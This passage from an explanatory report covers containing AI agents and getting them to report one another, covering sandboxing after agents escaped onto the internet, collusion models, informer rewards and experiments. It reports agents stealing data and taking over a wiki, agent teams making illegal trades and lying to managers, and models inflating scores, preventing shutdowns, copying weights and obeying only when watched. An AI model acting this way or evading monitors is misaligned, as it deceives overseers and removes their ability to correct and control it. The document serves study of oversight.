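During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make an AI safety case as rigorous as an aircraft's.

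In October, OpenAI went beyond its August plan. Campbell (2026) reported on the 23rd, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. This removes the most obvious way out, but OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor the experiments. The company also used hundreds of billions of tokens to have its models attack the new environment, and it plans to use such tests when deciding whether future training is safe to start.

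By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop research runs within 35 seconds of an order. This addresses what went wrong in September, if it works when needed.

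METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August and, according to 机器之心, found weaknesses that could have let hundreds of recent actions escape it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

### When the agents have different owners

OpenAI could do all this because it owned the agents, the machines and the network. Many companies' agents will deal with other companies' agents, and no single operator will be able to isolate or stop them all. The Australian government commissioned a framework for this situation from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into three tiers by who governs them.

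An insurer that uses agents to process claims can change or stop any part of the system if it owns all the agents. The framework calls this singular governance. If the insurer's agents negotiate repairs with garages' agents on a shared platform, governance is federated. The insurer can then stop only its own agents, so the platform's members have to agree beforehand on who may suspend another member's agents and what records everyone must keep. In an open environment, such as the public internet, there may be no such agreement. The insurer can withdraw its agents or refuse contact with others, but agents it doesn't know about will keep running.

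The German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over shows the difficulty. Its administrator could delete the agents' pages but couldn't stop the agents. OpenAI could stop them, but the damage was on somebody else's website.

For each risk they cover, Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act, and where nobody is, they describe the gap. A government can use the framework to see where voluntary arrangements are likely to fail, but they don't recommend policies. They also warn that some oversight methods depend on features of today's models that may not last. Readable chains of thought are probably the most important example.

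In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Checking each agent separately may not help. Baronchelli and colleagues had agents play a game that rewarded each one for choosing the same name as its partner, and the group could come to strongly prefer one name even though no agent showed that preference individually.

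The speed of such systems is another difficulty. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading sent US share prices plunging, and they largely recovered within about half an hour. If staff had 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm was real, the crash could have been over before they acted.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose putting boundaries around markets of this kind, which they call sandbox economies. They ask whether people design such an economy deliberately and how easily its effects pass into the human economy. Without deliberate design, they expect a huge agent economy to emerge with very little separating it from ours. As one alternative, they suggest auctions in which agents bid for resources with equal budgets, so that a richer owner's agent doesn't automatically win.

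Their later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), gives a safety reason for such boundaries. General intelligence might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone, so testing agents one at a time could miss it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose closed or partly closed markets with records that outsiders can audit, reputations for agents, and human oversight.

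Suppose delivery companies' agents trade time slots using credits that are worthless outside the market. If prices swing wildly, the agents lose only credits, and people can reset the market before any lorry moves. The lorries eventually have to move, so the market needs some connection to the outside world, just as the coding agents needed their store. The advantage is that there can be only a few such connections, and people know to put checks there.

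A boundary also does little to prevent collusion inside the market, since pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Reputations are unreliable too if one company can enter a thousand copies of its agent under different names, because the copies can recommend one another. The market must therefore verify who owns each agent. These measures are still proposals, and their value will depend on whether companies accept a market that is less convenient than the open internet.

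### Do barriers only have to buy time?

Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle". A developer can strengthen its sandboxes, she told Sabin (2026) in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, but its agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives haven't changed, will look for whatever holes remain. She wants AI companies, researchers and governments to develop a science of training models that have no motive to cheat, and minimum standards for every developer.

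One reply is that barriers don't have to hold forever. They only have to delay the agents until people can respond, just as a safe only has to resist a burglar until the police arrive. Containment then works if:

B > D + R + S

Here B is the time agents need to get through the barriers and do serious harm, D is the time until an alarm, R is the time people take to respond, and S is the time it takes to stop the agents.

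In the September incident, D was at most 15 minutes, R was about three minutes and S was about 150 minutes, for a total of up to about 168 minutes. If OpenAI can now stop a run in 35 seconds, the total for the same incident would fall to up to about 19 minutes. In July, more than three days passed between the agents' first successful contact with the outside internet and their first theft of private data from Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to stop them if anyone had responded to the warning signs.

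Cotra's objection is about B, which shrinks as agents get better at finding flaws. For example, if agents needed 13 hours to do serious harm this year and that time halved every six months, after three years they would need about 12 minutes, less than the 19 that OpenAI would need. Defenders can get faster too, but a person can't review an alarm in much less than three minutes. OpenAI's long-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would remove this limit but also let a false alarm stop important work before anyone checked it.

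In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), the policy researcher Ritika Verma raises a problem with D, arguing that AI companies locked their systems down quickly after the summer's incidents but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. If nobody notices the agents, no delay is long enough. The July agents were fairly easy to detect because they wrote openly about their plans, and an operator shouldn't assume that later ones will.

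Groups are also harder to contain because agents can combine their working time. Suppose a barrier takes ten days to break and every run ends after two days. No agent can break it alone, but five can if each leaves notes for the next. To make each run start from scratch, the operator must find and erase everything earlier agents left behind, which OpenAI had not managed to do in July.

Removing the motive to cheat would avoid this race, but a developer can't yet verify that retraining has removed it. Cotra's call for common rules is easier to support. OpenAI's two pauses added up to almost a month, and a competitor that didn't pause could have used that time to get ahead. If the same rules applied to everyone, companies that paused would lose less ground to competitors.

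A stronger reason not to rely on barriers alone is that many agents have to work outside them. A model in training can practise on stored web pages, but an agent that books flights or maintains a website has to reach real systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly emphasises sandboxes for research, but alignment tests and close monitoring for models that OpenAI's own staff use. An operator can narrow a working agent's access, record what it does and stop it quickly, but can't take it offline without ending its work.

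## Can AI systems be relied on to report one another?

A company with thousands of agents can't assign a person to watch each one. Other agents are often better placed to notice trouble, because they read the same files and messages. If one agent had told OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face on the day it began, the company would have known nine days sooner. There is no evidence that any agent tried to report it, and even one that judged the activity malicious only stayed out of it.

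An operator can try to make AI systems more likely to report one another by rewarding reports, penalising collusion or training models to be honest. Experiments so far support penalties and honesty training more than rewards, which few researchers have tested. They also suggest that many models tend to protect another agent rather than report it.

### When collusion is fragile

Some researchers assume that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one, which would make it pointless to use one to check another. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, disagreed. He argued that collusion depends on conditions that designers can mostly choose, and he repeated the list in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*:

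| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Only a few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Defectors | It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | Systems share a history and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few narrow channels |
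| Repetition | They deal with one another repeatedly and see the results | Each makes one decision and sees little of the others |
| Shared knowledge | All of them know that these conditions hold | They know little about their common situation |

Drexler thinks designers have practical reasons to prefer the right-hand column anyway. Someone who wants a reliable answer will ask several different systems and have others look for mistakes, and any of these critics might expose a deception. For large projects, he suggests that competing models propose plans and that people choose among them with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents would then carry out the plan in small steps, while separate systems checked the work and reported to people.

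Suppose 20 reviewers see a false answer, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 1% (0.8^20). If they are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 80%.

The July group, mostly copies of one model with a shared message board, fits the left-hand column well except for its size. Being large didn't make the group easier to stop, because it could carry on without the agents that refused. Large numbers protect an operator only if one refusal can stop the scheme, for instance because the agent that refuses also reports it to somebody who will act.

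### Systems that may be too alike

The cheapest way to get 20 reviewers is to run one model 20 times. A copy deciding whether to report may reason that the others will decide as it does, and that they will all do better if they stay silent. An operator can allow for this by counting all the copies as one reviewer, but then the extra copies add no assurance.

Models from different companies may also be more alike than they look, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them for similar work. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers it plausible that they will become more alike as they improve. Poor reasoners each go wrong in their own way, but for a given situation and goal there is a best action, and good reasoners will tend to find it. The essay's main case doesn't depend on this argument.

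Two systems can reason alike and still want different things, just as two chess grandmasters may analyse a position in the same way while each wants to win. But similar reasoning would help the systems predict each other, which would make it easier for them to trust each other in a deal.

Drexler's argument is a good reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable, because it only has to show that some arrangements of systems would not collude. It is harder for an operator to determine whether its own arrangement is one of them. According to the list, differences between systems help, but it gives no way to measure whether two systems differ enough.

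### What an honest report costs

An operator could also reward AI systems for reporting one another. In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole analysed a similar problem, in which an owner relies on a supervisor who might strike a secret deal with the worker.

In a simple version, a report would cost the worker an amount S, so the worker will pay up to S to prevent it. Secret payments are awkward, and only a fraction k of the bribe's value reaches the supervisor. Silence is therefore worth at most k·S to the supervisor, and the owner has to offer a reward R of at least that much:

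R ≥ k·S

If S is 100 and k is 0.6, the reward must be 60. If the owner makes bribes harder to pass on, so that k falls to 0.2, a reward of 20 is enough. Using three independent supervisors also lowers the reward each one needs. With k back at 0.6, the worker has to bribe all three out of the same 100, so the owner needs to offer each one 20.

AI agents may be able to bribe one another more efficiently than people can. An agent that bribes its supervisor with a copy of a useful file still has the file, so the bribe may be worth more to the supervisor than the wrongdoer gives up, which would put k above 1. If k were 1.5 and a report would make the wrongdoer lose 100, the reward for reporting would have to be 150. Wrongdoers can also pool their bribes. If a report would make ten agents lose 100 each, they can offer 1,000 between them, and the reward must be 600 even at k = 0.6.

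The larger problem is that the supervisor may want the wrongdoer to succeed. Call the value it places on that success V. The condition becomes:

R ≥ k·S + V

A copy might share the wrongdoer's goal and value its success at 100, which raises the reward needed from 60 to 160. Such a copy would stay silent even without a bribe. The operator can't observe V, so it doesn't know how much to offer. It may also have nothing suitable to offer, since an agent that cares only about the hidden outcome will value money or computing time only as a means to it.

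V can also be negative. A supervisor that dislikes cheating enough will report it without any reward and turn down bribes.

### Cartel law for agents

Competition authorities have long rewarded informers. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. One member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Such programmes typically offer full immunity only to the first firm to come forward, so every member has to worry that another will confess first.

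Idowu and colleagues look for AI versions of this and four other tools:

| Tool | Among people | Among AI agents | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans, prison | Lower scores, fewer tools, exclusion from a platform | An owner can restart a punished agent as a new one |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first to confess | Immunity or a reward for the first agent to report | False reports, and agents unaware that they are colluding |
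| Audits | Statistical screens, then close inspection | Full logs, random checks, replayed episodes | Copies that merely behave alike look like conspirators |
| Market design | Sealed bids, less public price data | Single decisions, restricted messages, a mix of models | The same limits get in the way of useful teamwork |
| Governance | Outside observers, staff rotation | Outside audits, rotating monitors, gradual release | Agents make too many decisions for people to review |

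A fine deters a firm because the firm expects to exist next year. An agent whose run ends tonight has no future to protect, and the next instance won't remember the punishment. The penalty has to fall on something that lasts, such as the model or the company that runs it. Penalising a model in training can change how later instances behave, but it does so by altering the model, not by deterring any agent. Penalties can deter a company if someone can prove what its agents did. Punishing an agent also doesn't remove its bad example, since Vaid found that rejecting a cheat gave little protection against others copying it.

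Leniency for agents that report others could encourage them to profit from a scheme before reporting it, take turns colluding and collecting the reward, or accuse innocent rivals. Their reports may also be hard to check, since an agent may offer only a summary, while a human informer can bring emails and documents.

Pricing programs that have learned by trial and error to keep prices high have no agreement to confess. A proposal by Banerjee, which Idowu and colleagues describe, instead makes it safer for a seller to cut its price. The platform promises to cover the losses of the first seller to do so if the others punish it by cutting their own prices. If every seller believes the promise, prices fall at once and the platform never has to pay.

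*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards for informers in simulations and on physical robots. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins, and the deposits of agents caught colluding can fund the rewards. An agent that reports another pays a second deposit, which it loses if the report is false. Encryption hides the informer's identity, even from the system's manager. According to the researchers, agents informed on their partners, and the system performed about as well as one without collusion.

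Liu and colleagues' results assume that each agent independently pursues its own payoff, which may not hold for copies. In the supervisor model, that assumption means V is zero. They also recognise that a colluding group can respond by demanding deposits from its members, which anyone who informs would lose. The operator would then have to cover that loss as well.

Sometimes the wrongdoer is the operator. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that society should protect, and perhaps require, whistleblowing by artificial agents, taking whistleblowing to mean telling an outside body that could put the matter right. A contained agent can't reach such a body unless somebody gives it a way to do so, and the body would need to check the agent's reports because the agent may have seen only part of what happened.

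### Fines on a simulated market

Penalties have better experimental support. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two AI-run firms repeatedly decided how much to produce of two goods. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past quantities, prices and profits. They could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one good. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), using ordinary competition between two firms as the baseline.

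The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program looked for signs of market division, and firms faced a warning, then fines of 35 to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms could also earn back their good standing.

| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
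|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had little effect, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The penalties worked much better, but the program had to use them often. It issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

The program looked for specialisation and concentration, which the collusion score also measures, so some agents may have learned to avoid those signs while still holding back production. Total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests a real change, though the fines may explain part of the drop.

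Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for penalties to deter collusion:

p·S ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and G is what a firm gains by colluding. If G is 40 and S is 100, deterring the firm takes at least a 40% chance of a penalty. Doubling S to 200 would cut this to 20%. But if the operator relies on a supervisor that can take bribes, doubling S also doubles the reward needed to keep the supervisor honest, from 60 to 120 in the earlier example. The experiment avoided this problem because its detector was a fixed program that couldn't be bribed. The experiment therefore shows that agents respond to reliable penalties, but it doesn't test whether one agent would report another.

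### Three agents and one insider tip

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a chance to profit from an illegal tip. An agent managing a firm's investments learns privately that two companies are about to merge, while the public advice is not to trade. It decides what to do, explains its decision to a manager, and then answers when the manager asks directly whether it knew about the merger.

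In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a team of three divided the work. One agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the decision and wrote to the manager. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, with 100 runs for each combination of instructions and pressure.

Adding two agents that could have objected made the illegal trade more common. Single agents made it in 35.4% of runs, and teams in 68.2%. When the organisation's survival was threatened, the rates were 41.5% and 95.6%. After trading, both single agents and teams hid the reason in about 91% of their reports. Teams lied persistently about twice as often as single agents, mainly because they had made the trade more often.

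The division of labour may explain some of this. The first agent's role was to pass on relevant signals, including private ones, so the illegal tip reached the others as an ordinary part of the work. Only the last agent wrote to the manager, so the experiment doesn't show whether the others would have reported the trade if they could have.

Onyame and colleagues then tried honesty training. They first trained the models on general examples of admitting past dishonesty and disclosing harmful instructions, none of which involved insider trading. In the second stage, each model wrote its own answers and was trained on them with word-by-word guidance from a smaller model that had already had honesty training. Persistent lying by teams fell from 62% of all runs to 30% after the first stage and 15% after the second.

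In terms of the supervisor model, this training tries to make V negative, so that an agent tells the truth without payment. Encouragingly, it succeeded in a situation it had not covered. But when one model worked in teams under a high risk of detection, the second stage of training raised its rate of illegal trades from 15% to 20%. The tested models were also much weaker than the agents in the July incident, and an AI judge decided which answers were deceptive.

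### Models that protect a colleague

An AI supervisor with no stake in another system's scheme may still try to protect that system from punishment. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from six developers for this tendency. In one task, a model had to score another agent's work, which deserved to fail, and had information that a low score would lead to that agent's shutdown. In another, the model managed files on a server that was about to close. The files included the other agent's weights, which the model's instructions did not permit it to save.

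All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being asked. They inflated scores, changed settings to prevent a shutdown, moved weights to another server, or followed the rules only when they expected to be watched. They did this more for agents that had cooperated with them before, in up to 99% of runs, but some also protected agents they recognised as uncooperative.

Google DeepMind had suggested that earlier cases of models resisting shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that peer preservation "was not mentioned in the prompt at all", according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). But the models did learn about their history with the other agent, and some versions of the test put that history in the models' instructions.

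Other researchers repeated part of *Peer Preservation in LLMs* on five of its models and found the same pattern in most scenarios. Their rates were within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 for Gemini 3 Flash. Potter's team also got different results when it ran Gemini again with the same set-up, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how a current model will behave.

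The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and makes a conspiracy look less likely. It is less reassuring for an operator that wants honest reports, because a supervisor that protects both humans and AIs is no more useful than one that protects only AIs.

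The misbehavior was often deliberate. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognized in its reasoning that the action conflicted with its instructions, then justified it anyway. Some Claude models openly refused, on ethical grounds, to carry out a shutdown, which an operator can deal with much more easily than a false score.

Training may change the form of the behaviour without reducing it. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of protective misbehaviour was about 16% at the first stage and 15% at the last. The model moved weights less often, but it more often followed the rules only when observed.

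If models hesitate to report because the consequences seem too harsh, an operator might get more reports by making them milder. For example, a report could pause the agent and save its work while a person investigates. Milder consequences would also reduce the bribe a wrongdoer would offer to avoid being reported. But they deter less, so the operator would need to catch more of the wrongdoing. Researchers could test directly whether harsh consequences discourage reporting by giving models the same failing work to score and varying only what happens to the agent that produced it.

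### Would a different model family help?

Anderson advises monitoring agents with a model from another family. This makes sense if the main danger is that copies share a flaw or a goal, and it also fits Drexler's list. The evidence is mixed on whether model families differ enough.

Keppo and colleagues, whom Idowu and colleagues cite, found that AI pricing agents colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. The *Institutional AI* experiment found no benefit from using different models. Without rules, pairs of firms running on the same model had an average collusion score of about 3.0, while pairs running on models from different companies averaged 3.2. Those markets had only two firms, and both had the same reason to collude, so using different models did little to change their incentives.

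Peer preservation is another reason to doubt that AI systems can be relied on to report one another. It appeared in models from all six developers, so choosing a monitor from another company would not necessarily avoid it.

The term "family" is loose, so two monitors with different names may have started as the same model. Onyame and colleagues, for example, count three families among their seven models, but one consists of Llama models that the Chinese company DeepSeek retrained and another of Llama models from Meta.

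An outside monitor also has drawbacks. The operator may have to show confidential records to another company, possibly a competitor. The monitor may be weaker than the agents it monitors, and it may understand their shorthand less well than a copy of those agents would. METR's investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. A different model might have been more independent but no better at the work.

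A weaker monitor can be worth adding if it catches some of what a stronger one misses. Suppose an operator's own model misses 10% of harmful cases. If an outside model that is worse overall catches 40% of those, the two together miss 6%.

An operator that can protect its records has good reason to add a monitor from another model family, but no good reason to assume that the two monitors will fail independently. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often a monitor from one family catches what a monitor from another misses when agents collude. If both monitors tend not to report other AI systems when a report could get them shut down, the second may catch almost nothing that the first let pass.
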